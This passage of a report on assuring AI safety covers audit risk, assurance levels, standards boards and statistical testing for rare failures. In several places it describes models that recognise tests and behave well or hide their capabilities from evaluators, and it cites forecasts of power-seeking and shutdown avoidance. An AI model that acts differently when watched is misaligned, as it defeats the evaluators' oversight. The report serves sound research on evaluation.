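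Multiplying the factors also requires care, because the company and the evaluators may miss the same faults. Suppose half of all dosing faults appear in single questions and the other half only in long conversations. The company tests only single questions, so it catches all the faults there and none in long conversations, which makes control risk 50%. The evaluators would catch every fault in single questions and 80% of those in long conversations, so they would miss 10% of all faults, which seems to meet the target.

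But every fault the company misses is in a long conversation, where the evaluators miss 20% of faults. The true audit risk is therefore 10%, twice the target. If the evaluators had only repeated the company's tests, they would have missed every remaining fault, and the audit risk would have been 50%.

The formula is still correct if detection risk means the chance of missing a fault that has already got past the company. Evaluators seldom know that figure, and at best know how often they catch faults in general. A model that recognises tests makes the problem worse, because recognising them may lead it to behave well for both the company and the evaluators.

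So AI evaluators today could not measure a figure like the 10% in the worked example. The formula is more useful for planning. It implies that evaluators should do more work where they have less reason to trust the company's checks, and should use tests that differ from the company's.

### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable systems. An auditor at a higher level takes less on trust and examines more of the company. They gave these estimates in January 2026, and stressed that the costs were very uncertain:

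| Level | Duration | Typical access | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Some access to the insides of key systems; safety documents; samples of logs; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
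| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of computing; several audit teams; short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Each level also comes with a list of what an auditor could find, what the auditor would probably miss, and an example of a conclusion:

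| Level | Can detect | Cannot detect | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
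| AAL-2 | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | The auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule |
| AAL-3 | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate old findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Records of computing show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
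| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied encryption | Hardware checks confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even if it tried to evade them |

The example for AAL-1 reports only what the auditors did not find, as an accountant's limited assurance does. But an AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on the company's own statements, which the IAASB says are never sufficient evidence on their own. Brundage and colleagues admit that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields, but they include it because it is better than a company's self-assessment.

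None of the four levels is called "reasonable assurance", and none exactly matches an ordinary financial audit. Financial auditors aim for high confidence and look for fraud as well as error, which resembles AAL-3. But they may accept documents as genuine unless they have a reason for doubt, while an AAL-3 auditor has free access to the company for years. AAL-4 goes well beyond anything in accounting. It draws partly on the verification of arms control treaties, and its designers have in mind an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

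The levels combine how sure the auditor is with how much the auditor examined, which accountants keep separate. Confidence and breadth rise together in the table, so a hospital that wanted very high confidence about one product, and had no interest in the company's other models, would have trouble finding a level that fits. Brundage and colleagues combine the two deliberately because they want auditors at higher levels to rule out more abstraction errors, such as judging a whole company by one well-behaved system.

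They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all companies in this group and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing.

The target date for AAL-2 has now passed, but it was for when the method could be ready, so its passing doesn't show that AAL-2 audits have become normal. The date also depended on companies and auditors investing in standard methods and ways of protecting trade secrets. To show that an audit reached AAL-2, a company would need a report in which independent auditors state that they worked for months, reproduced some of the company's tests, interviewed staff in several departments, and confirmed that the model they examined was the one customers use. A press release that mentions outside testing is not enough. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are still in the future,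 and both assumed that significant investment would begin soon after January 2026.

Even a well-funded AAL-2 audit may struggle to keep up with new models. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. If an audit takes four months, the auditors may report on a model just as its successor is released. Their findings about how the company makes release decisions could still be useful, because that process changes more slowly.

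### Reasonable assurance in law

An earlier version of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill about the largest AI models, required developers to provide reasonable assurance that they would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties. After AI companies objected, legislators amended the bill that August to require developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model instead. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

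Reasonable care comes from the law of negligence and concerns conduct, so a court would ask whether the developer did what a careful developer would have done. Reasonable assurance concerns the strength of the grounds for believing that the model is safe enough. A developer might run every test that any expert recommends and still be unable to tell whether its model would help a terrorist. It may have taken reasonable care, but it would have had a much harder time claiming reasonable assurance and might have had to hold the model back.

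The change therefore probably made the duty easier to meet when the science is immature. It also made the duty more predictable, because courts have applied reasonable care to doctors, drivers and manufacturers for generations but had never applied reasonable assurance to an AI model. The amended duty still had force, since a court can find a whole industry careless. No one knows how much the two standards would have differed in practice, because the bill was vetoed and no court had to compare them.

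Nuclear regulation has used the phrase "reasonable assurance" for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission may license a reactor to operate only if it finds reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering public health and safety. Like accountants, the Commission does not equate the phrase with 95% or any other percentage.

However, "reasonable assurance" is backed by much more in nuclear power. The Commission has detailed written criteria for cooling systems, containment buildings and emergency plans. Its own engineers review the design, and its inspectors can enter the plant. Its finding is also about the plant itself, whereas a financial auditor gives an opinion on what a company has said about itself. An AI law that used the phrase without comparable criteria or inspection powers would lack most of what gives it force in nuclear regulation.

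### Where the comparison with auditing breaks down

An accountant can say that a figure is wrong because accounting rules specify how to calculate it. The IAASB makes suitable criteria a condition for accepting any assurance work. The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and readers must be able to see them. The IAASB points out that without such criteria, anyone can interpret the conclusion in their own way. Its example is customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases.

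Safety evaluators mostly lack suitable criteria. One evaluator may judge a chatbot harmless because it refuses dangerous requests, and another because experts find nothing useful in its answers. Lam and colleagues found no consensus on how to perform an AI audit, and warned that audits of uneven quality could defeat the purpose of the laws that require them. They also warned that auditors could become liable for false assurance. Evaluators who offer only limited assurance still need suitable criteria, because the IAASB holds that criteria unsuitable for one level of assurance are unsuitable for the other.

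When there are no suitable criteria for judging a subject, evaluators can narrow it until there are. The IAASB allows this as long as the report makes clear that it covers only part of the original subject. There are no agreed criteria for "a safe chatbot", but pharmacists largely agree on the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, so an evaluator can check whether a chatbot states it correctly. An evaluator can also check whether a company ran the tests it said it ran and obeyed its own release rule. The comparison with auditing works well for such claims but badly for a claim that a model has no dangerous capabilities, since there is no agreed procedure for showing that.

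Another difficulty is that people who read a safety evaluation nearly always want to know about the future. The pharmacy is interested in how the chatbot behaved in March only as a guide to how it will behave in June. Financial accounts, by contrast, mostly describe a year that is over, and auditors do not promise that the company will survive the next one. The IAASB likewise limits a conclusion about a process to the period that the evaluator examined.

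Safety evaluations also differ from financial audits in what they examine. An auditor can usually sample from a complete list of invoices, and examining an invoice does not change it. An evaluator has no complete list of the questions customers will ask, and a model may answer differently when it recognises a test.

Readers may also mistake assurance for a guarantee. Accountants have long complained of an "expectation gap" between what an audit can establish and what the public thinks it establishes. The gap is likely to be wider for AI, because most readers have never seen an evaluation fail. A customer who sees "independently audited" on a chatbot's home page may reasonably think someone has shown it to be safe. The IAASB lets practitioners use such a symbol only if a written report is readily available with it, and suggests linking the symbol to the report. AI evaluators could adopt that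 rule immediately.

These objections are strong reasons not to give "reasonable assurance" for a general claim that an AI system is safe, but weaker reasons to abandon the rest of the accountants' method. Without agreed criteria for safety, evaluators can still state how confident they are, describe the work behind that confidence and decline to draw a conclusion when the evidence is missing.

### Standards boards

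Someone would have to write the missing criteria. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues argue that publishing more auditing standards is not enough and may do harm, because inconsistent standards multiply and companies ignore them. They draw on the experience of accounting, aviation, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals to argue for a permanent board that develops and updates methods for auditing AI. They also want audits to cover the whole process of developing a system, not just the finished product.

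Brundage and colleagues similarly propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The government would give final approval to the body's standards, and the body could punish bad auditors by withdrawing their accreditation. This power adds a way of enforcing standards to the proposal by Manheim and colleagues, which concentrates on who keeps them current.

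A board makes sense where experts broadly agree and only need someone to decide. It could settle, for example, how to report a scope limitation or which version of a model an auditor must test. But nobody knows how to prove that a model lacks a capability. If a board wrote a rule for this anyway, companies could pass the test and claim an assurance that the science does not support. A sensible board would leave claims that a model lacks a capability out of its standards, or allow only limited assurance for them with a plain warning.

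A board is also another institution that people may distrust. Lam and colleagues describe a "regress of mistrust", in which public doubt shifts from the company to the auditor, who then needs auditing too. They recommend publishing the criteria and at least some results, which lets outsiders check part of the work without having to trust another auditor.

### The role of internal audit

Companies can also improve their own checks. Gomez and colleagues argue that AI developers should consider setting up internal audit teams, which work for the company but report directly to its board of directors, so that the managers whose work they examine do not control what the board hears. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice already have to assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to their board or an equivalent body.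 The code lets them choose who does the work.

Internal auditors ask whether a safeguard is well designed and whether it works in practice. In an invented example from Gomez and colleagues, a company has a procedure for investigating incidents, but its incident logs keep too little of each conversation for anyone to work out what went wrong. By the time an investigation starts, the system has deleted the evidence under its normal retention rules. An evaluator who only sent prompts to the model would never discover this.

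In an illustrative annual plan, the team spends 100 days checking the company's tests for dangerous hacking abilities, 100 checking its filters and 80 checking its response to incidents. Such a team can lower control risk by getting faults fixed, and it can give outside evaluators a better estimate of that risk than they would get by relying on the managers' word.

Internal auditors may have wide access to sensitive information without it leaving the company, but outsiders have reason to doubt their independence, particularly where a founder dominates the board. Few specialists understand both auditing and advanced AI. Gomez and colleagues suggest a mixed team, in which a chief auditor inside the company brings in outside experts for particular jobs.

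The IAASB requires outside evaluators to assess an internal team's competence, its methods and whether its position in the company lets it be objective before they rely on its work. They should also ask which tests the team ran. If it tested for dosing faults only with single questions, the outside evaluators will learn most by testing long conversations themselves.

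## From a tolerated risk to a testing requirement

The pharmacy and the chatbot company can now work out how long to test. They agreed that more than one dangerous dose in 1,000 replies would be material, so the test has to exclude a failure rate, p, of 0.001. They also need a detection risk, which is the chance they will accept of missing a chatbot that fails that often. If the test questions are independent and the pharmacists find no dangerous dose, the number of questions they need is

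n = ln(detection risk) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. This is the formula for a test without failures, solved for n.

At a detection risk of 5%, they need 2,995 questions. In the earlier audit example, the evaluators could accept a detection risk of 10% because they trusted the company's own checks to stop half of all faults. At that risk, they would need 2,302 questions. If the tolerated rate were one in 10,000, they would need 29,956 questions at 5% and 23,025 at 10%. Doubling the detection risk therefore shortens the test by less than a quarter, while cutting the tolerated rate to a tenth makes it ten times as long.

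When readers care about total harm, p depends on how much people use the product. Suppose the office agent's customers would accept at most 100 deleted records a month in total. At ten million tasks a month, p is one in 100,000 and the evaluators need 299,572 clean test tasks. If the developer limited the agent to 100,000 tasks a month, p would be one in 1,000 and 2,995 clean test tasks would be enough.

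The detection risk also has to cover mistakes in the test. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the evaluators made an error that would hide every failure, such as testing the wrong version. To keep the total detection risk at 10%, they need 2,943 clean trials instead of 2,302. If the chance of such an error is above 10%, no number of trials is enough, and they should spend their money on checking the test instead.

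### Good systems that fail the test

A test that allows no failures will reject many acceptable systems. A chatbot that gives a dangerous dose once in 2,000 replies is twice as safe as the pharmacy requires, but it has only a 22% chance of answering 2,995 questions without a failure. Even one that does so once in 10,000 replies would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

The company can reduce this problem with a longer test that allows one failure. With about 4,740 questions, the detection risk is still 5%, and the chatbot that fails once in 10,000 replies passes 92% of the time. The company has to choose this plan before testing starts, because extending a 2,995-question test after a failure would raise the detection risk above 5%.

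### Weighing a wrong release against a delay

So far the 5% is only a convention. Kaur derives the strength of evidence a developer needs from the harm done by releasing an unsafe model and the harm done by delaying an acceptable one.

The calculation starts with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Suppose a faulty chatbot fails once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one fails once in 2,000. The faulty one has a 59.4% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure, and the acceptable one has a 77.1% chance. The likelihood ratio for a test with no failures is 59.4/77.1, or 0.77. A ratio of 1 would mean the result doesn't favor either hypothesis.

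After the test, the odds that the chatbot is faulty equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the evaluators initially put the chance of a fault at 50%, a clean result on 520 prompts lowers it only to about 44%.

To decide whether that is low enough, let L be the cost of a wrong release divided by the cost of an unneeded delay. Releasing the chatbot is the better choice when

chance it is faulty × L ≤ chance it is acceptable

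This means that the odds after the test must be no higher than 1/L. Since those odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, the developer should release only if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

If a wrong release would be 100 times as bad as a delay, and the developer's prior odds that the system is unsafe are even, a clean result must lower those odds by a factor of at least 100. This requires a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, that takes 9,204 prompts.

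Kaur turns this into a table of what an evaluator may claim after a test without failures. The figures are the numbers of independent trials needed for each claim, and they assume that an acceptable system fails half as often as a faulty one:

| Permitted claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upper bound on the failure rate | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
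| The odds of a fault are 2 times lower | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A faulty system had less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of a fault are 10 times lower | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds of a fault are 100 times lower | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest public test suite in Kaur's review has 2,100 items, enough for every claim in the first column. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, it supports only an upper bound and a twofold change in the odds, and for rarer failures only the upper bound. Kaur treats 100,000 trials as the most anyone could feasibly run, and at a failure rate of one in 100,000, even that many would not halve the odds.

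Lowering the odds that a system is faulty by a factor of ten takes more trials than keeping a faulty system's chance of passing below 5%, because acceptable systems sometimes fail too. A faulty system with a failure rate of one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure, but an acceptable one has only a 22% chance. A clean run therefore lowers the odds by a factor of only about 4.5.

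Kaur also reports that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and a suspected failure rate of 1%, a clean result carries about 1.4 times as much information. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results are evidence of safety in that case. A faulty chatbot would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so one failure makes the odds of a fault about seven times lower, and a clean result makes them about 14 times lower. When the suspected rate is 0.1%, a single failure is evidence of a fault, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result.

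### When people disagree about the inputs

Nobody can look up L or the prior odds. A developer may think a wrong release would cost ten times as much as a delay, while a regulator puts the ratio at 1,000. Applying Kaur's rule to a suspected failure rate of one in 1,000 shows how much their disagreement matters:

| Prior chance of a fault | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 21 | 4,622 |
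| 10% | 211 | 4,813 | 9,414 |
| 50% | 4,602 | 9,204 | 13,806 |
| 90% | 8,993 | 13,595 | 18,197 |

In the lower rows, the disagreement has a modest effect because the requirement depends on the logarithm of L, so each tenfold increase in L adds about 4,600 trials. A developer and a regulator who both start from even odds but differ on L by a factor of 100 would ask for 4,602 and 13,806 trials, and could settle the dispute by running the longer test.

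In the top row, the prior can remove almost all need for testing. A developer who is 99% sure that its chatbot is acceptable needs only 21 prompts if it sets L at 100, and none if it sets L at 10. The arithmetic is right, since there is little point in testing for a fault that the developer has good reason to think is absent. But the developer may have no such reason, and it benefits from being confident.

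The number of trials needed also depends on how an acceptable system is defined. If a faulty chatbot fails at a rate of one in 1,000 and an acceptable one fails a tenth as often, cutting the odds of a fault by a factor of 100 takes about 5,100 trials instead of 9,204. If the acceptable one fails nine-tenths as often, it takes about 46,000 trials because the two are so hard to tell apart. Comparing only two failure rates is also a simplification, since a real system can have any failure rate.

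The rule is still useful because it makes disagreements explicit. A developer who claims to have tested enough must state a failure rate, a prior and a ratio of costs, and outsiders can challenge each of them. A regulator could also prevent the worst abuse by requiring developers to start from even odds unless they publish evidence for a lower prior. The rule also shows when running more prompts of the same kind is impractical, because even modest values of L and the prior would require hundreds of thousands of trials.

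### Better tests instead of longer ones

The number of trials matters less if each one is good at telling faulty systems from acceptable ones. Kaur describes a test by two detection rates. The first, q1, is the chance that one trial produces a failure if the system is faulty, and q0 is the chance that it does so if the system is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of n clean trials is then

[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

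Kaur illustrates this with invented figures for a week-long campaign by a skilled attacker, or any similar effort that counts as one trial. Suppose the campaign breaks 90% of faulty systems and 10% of acceptable ones. An acceptable system is then nine times as likely to survive as a faulty one, so one clean campaign makes the odds of a fault nine times lower, and three make them 729 times lower. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match one clean campaign.

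If the campaign instead breaks 90% of faulty systems and 85% of acceptable ones, each clean result lowers the odds that the system is faulty by a factor of only 1.5. Five such results together are weaker evidence than one clean result from a campaign that breaks 90% of faulty systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign broke 90% of both, a clean result would not change the odds.

These figures are illustrative, and Kaur did not measure them, but a 90%/85% test could easily arise. If testers fail a chatbot for naming a poison found in school chemistry books, they will "break" nearly every chatbot, including those that give no usable help. The detection risk of one campaign is 10% in both examples, so an evaluator who reports only that figure leaves out half of what a reader needs. So does a developer that advertises how often its testers break models.

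To measure q1, evaluators need a positive control, a system known to have the fault. For the medicine chatbot, they could train a copy to give dangerous doses in certain situations, hand it to testers who do not know what is wrong with it, and record how often they find the fault. To measure q0, they would also give the testers some copies without the fault.

A small set of controls gives only a rough estimate of q1. If the testers find the fault in 18 of 20 faulty copies, the estimate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. With q0 at 10%, a clean campaign divides the odds of a fault by nine if q1 is 90%, but by less than three if q1 is 68%.

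The control also has to resemble the fault that evaluators fear. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident during training. A model that recognises the test and hides what it can do may also be harder to catch than the control, so the estimate of q1 would be too high and the clean result would be weaker evidence than it looked. Estimating q0 is harder still, because evaluators need models they already know to be acceptable. If they know only an upper limit for q0, they can use that limit without overstating their evidence. Kaur says that AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

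### Lessons from aircraft and cars

Engineers faced the same arithmetic long before chatbots existed. A common target for software that keeps an aircraft flying is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, they would have to run the software for about three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take more than 340 years.

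Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods could not establish reliability at this level. They found that models that predict reliability from the rate at which engineers find and fix faults also needed too much testing.

Several teams could instead write the same program separately and have the versions vote on the output. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours, independently of the others, they would almost never all fail at once. Butler and Finelli objected that this assumes independence. Programmers may make the same mistake at the same difficult point, and showing that they don't would take as much testing as before.

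Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that a long run without failure is weak evidence that an equally long one will follow. If someone starts with no preference among possible failure rates and then sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is only about 50%. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood wrote that the levels of reliability one can scientifically justify are "relatively modest".

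Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did the calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had a death rate no higher than that, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

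AI evaluators have an advantage over car makers because they can ask a chatbot thousands of questions in an hour. But they know less about what users will ask than car makers know about roads, and chatbots, unlike cars, don't stay unchanged for 12 years.

### Forecasting from near misses

All these calculations use only whether the system failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also uses how close it came to failing. A chatbot's refusal is much more worrying if it had a one in 20 chance of complying with the request than if it had a one in a million chance.

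Their method has four steps:

1. Collect a few hundred queries of the kind that the model will meet in use.
2. For each query, estimate the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. Evaluators can sample many responses or, for a particular harmful sentence, read its probability from the model.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and fit a line showing how quickly the highest values rise as the number of queries grows.
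4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

The line is straight only on a particular scale. If p is an elicitation probability, its score is −ln(−ln p). Let n be the number of queries, so that one query in n has a score at least this high. The method assumes that

ln(1/n) = a × score + b

for the highest scores, and estimates a and b from the ten queries. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict floods larger than any on record.

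Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a one in 100 million chance of producing a recipe for poison, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. With ten times as many queries, the number of zeros in the odds has halved, from eight to four. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will produce a recipe one time in 100, and the worst of 100,000 will produce one one time in ten. Evaluators who sampled one response to each of 1,000 queries would probably have seen nothing wrong.

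Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with the worst query in larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The models were versions of Claude that Anthropic has since replaced.

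The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct probability 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 in their misuse tests, 86% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst. A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a forecast of one in 1,000 could mean one in 100. A developer that relied on the method to approve releases would underestimate the risk about a third of the time.

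The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one response would be harmful if the model answered every query once. This chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful response, because small probabilities add up over hundreds of thousands of queries.

Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, although a chatbot can give the same instructions in many ways. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test with 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 responses to each and checking them for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time. Their forecasts were also fairly accurate on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, but a model's choice between two written options may not show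 what it would do as an agent.

The method assumes that test queries come from the same source as queries after release. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the sources differ, and they acknowledge that attackers may change their approach after seeing how the model responds. The ten highest probabilities also have to be far enough into the tail for the line to be straight. The largest query sets in the forecasts were about 1,000 times the size of the test set, while a popular chatbot can receive billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but checking this before release would be too expensive.

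### Newer ways to measure rare failures

Measuring a very small elicitation probability can take thousands of samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number by sampling from an unsafe copy of the model, which produces harmful responses more often. They weight each harmful response by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the copy. If the copy gives a response one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 10,000, the response counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, while ordinary testing would need 10 to 20 times as many.

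Their results also show that a single response can greatly understate the risk. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The model complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely response, but it complied at least once with 74% when they sampled 10,000 responses to each. Small changes in the wording of a request could also change the probability of compliance by several orders of magnitude, although the group could still predict the average and worst risk for new requests fairly well. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators can use it only if the developer grants them access or publishes the weights.

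*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of a rare failure from the model's responses alone. It does this in stages. If one prompt in ten produces a very long response, one in ten of those an extremely long one, and one in ten of those an endless one, the chance of an endless response is one in 1,000. After each stage, the program searches near the worst prompts it has found, so it doesn't waste trials on ordinary ones. The researchers needed as few as 200 trials, and tested the method on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten models with published weights.

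So far they have studied responses that are too long or repetitive, not dangerous ones. Finding stages on the way to a harmful recipe may be harder, because a refusal doesn't show how close the model came to complying. Their prompts also come from a mathematical procedure rather than from users, and they warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often a failure will happen in real use.

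Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI addressed the choice of prompts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next response. OpenAI now uses this method alongside its other tests before a release. It makes the test inputs much more realistic, but it cannot include requests that people will make only once the new model can handle them. Eshra and colleagues point out that the method also becomes imprecise when failures are rare enough.

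*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead proposes changing the model, by fine-tuning it so that Jones and colleagues' method forecasts its worst risks more accurately. A developer could plan better around such a model, but its failures would not necessarily be rarer. Training a model on the measure used to judge it might also make that measure less trustworthy, so someone would have to check the forecasts with a separate test.

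These methods extend testing by perhaps a few factors of ten. They work well for warning a developer that a release is riskier than its clean tests suggest, but they are weaker grounds for calling a release safe, because each assumes something about the part of the tail that nobody has seen.

### Claims that testing cannot support

When testing is not enough, a developer can make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of argument that safety cases typically use: that the model is unable to do the harm, that other measures would prevent the harm even if the model were able to do it, and that the model is unlikely to try.

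To argue that the office agent will not cause a blackout, the power company could show that the agent's account can read data from the grid but cannot send commands to it. Security engineers could inspect the permissions and try to bypass them, and the company could require a human operator to approve every command to the grid. The claim would then depend mainly on the permissions and the operator, and much less on how the agent behaves.

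Each part of the argument still needs evidence, and the parts may fail together. Suppose the agent attempts a dangerous command once in 1,000 tasks and a filter misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in a million tasks. But if the agent tends to go wrong in situations the filter handles badly, the filter may miss one in ten of its dangerous commands, and one will get through every 10,000 tasks. Butler and Finelli found the same problem with programs written by separate teams. Kaur suggests that a safety case should claim no more confidence than its pieces of evidence can jointly support, but has not worked out how to combine different kinds of evidence.

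Some of that evidence can come from experiments with people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should measure how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm. If 2% of novices complete a safe stand-in for a dangerous task using a search engine and 10% complete it with the model's help, the model has made them five times as likely to complete it.

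Vaccaro and colleagues recommend using enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying increase (a detection risk of 5%). They also object to studies that treat "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, since a study with ten participants will rarely find a significant difference, whatever it measures. To claim that the model adds little, an evaluator should use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an increase larger than a limit set in advance.

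A developer can also reduce what it needs to prove by restricting the release. It might offer the office agent only to companies that keep backups, or give the agent read-only access to records. The evaluators would then need to rule out fewer ways the agent could harm customers, but the product would be less useful.

Releasing a product in stages lets the developer collect evidence from real use while limiting the damage. Littlewood and Strigini's result suggests that the early stages should be small. Someone who treats all failure rates as equally likely at first, and then sees 3,000 trials without a failure, should expect about a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next 3,000 uses, but only about 9% in the next 300. Better prior evidence would lower both figures.

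Staged release depends on monitoring because it works only if someone notices the failures. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries, which could warn a developer before the first harmful response appears. When the developer can undo a mistake, such as by restoring deleted records from a backup, staged release and monitoring can provide much of the support for a safety claim. They provide far less when the harm is irreversible. If a chatbot gives someone a working recipe for a biological weapon, that person still has the recipe even if the developer blocks later requests.

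### Thresholds in developers' own frameworks

Many AI companies publish frameworks for deciding whether a model is too dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which the company must add protections. Nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

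These thresholds mostly describe abilities in words. For example, a model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. An evaluator must decide how much assistance is meaningful before calculating a sample size.

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But no company stated how probable a harm of a given severity could be before the risk became unacceptable, so an outsider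 cannot work out p from these definitions.

The companies also gave no measurable standard that their safeguards against misuse had to meet, and none showed that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated limit. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to consider what competitors were doing when deciding whether their own protections were adequate, which makes it harder to hold them to a threshold fixed in advance.

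Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies had written down, and a company may use stricter numbers internally. The grading involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. Anthropic's score is for an older version of its policy, because the company published a new one in February 2026, after the assessment.

Companies have good reason not to publish a tolerated probability for a catastrophe that nobody knows how to estimate, but that reason does not apply to every safeguard. Stelling and colleagues give an example of a measurable standard, which is that attempts to defeat a safeguard must succeed less than 1% of the time. A company could test this with 299 independent attempts if it accepted a 5% chance of passing a safeguard that doesn't meet the standard. Every attempt would have to fail, and the attempts would have to resemble those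 of real attackers.

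## What laws and codes require

If a large AI developer promises in its published framework that attempts to defeat its safeguards will succeed less than 1% of the time, California can fine it for breaking that promise. State law does not require the developer to make the promise.

A regulator can check whether a developer followed its own framework, or whether the framework was good enough. If a framework calls for 50 test prompts for each harm, a developer that runs all 50 without a failure has followed it, but the result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 5.8%. A developer that commits to 2,995 prompts and runs only 2,900 has broken its own rule, even though it has far better evidence.

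California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most advanced models, and all three mainly require developers to do what they said they would. The European Union's rules also address the quality of the testing.

### California's SB 53

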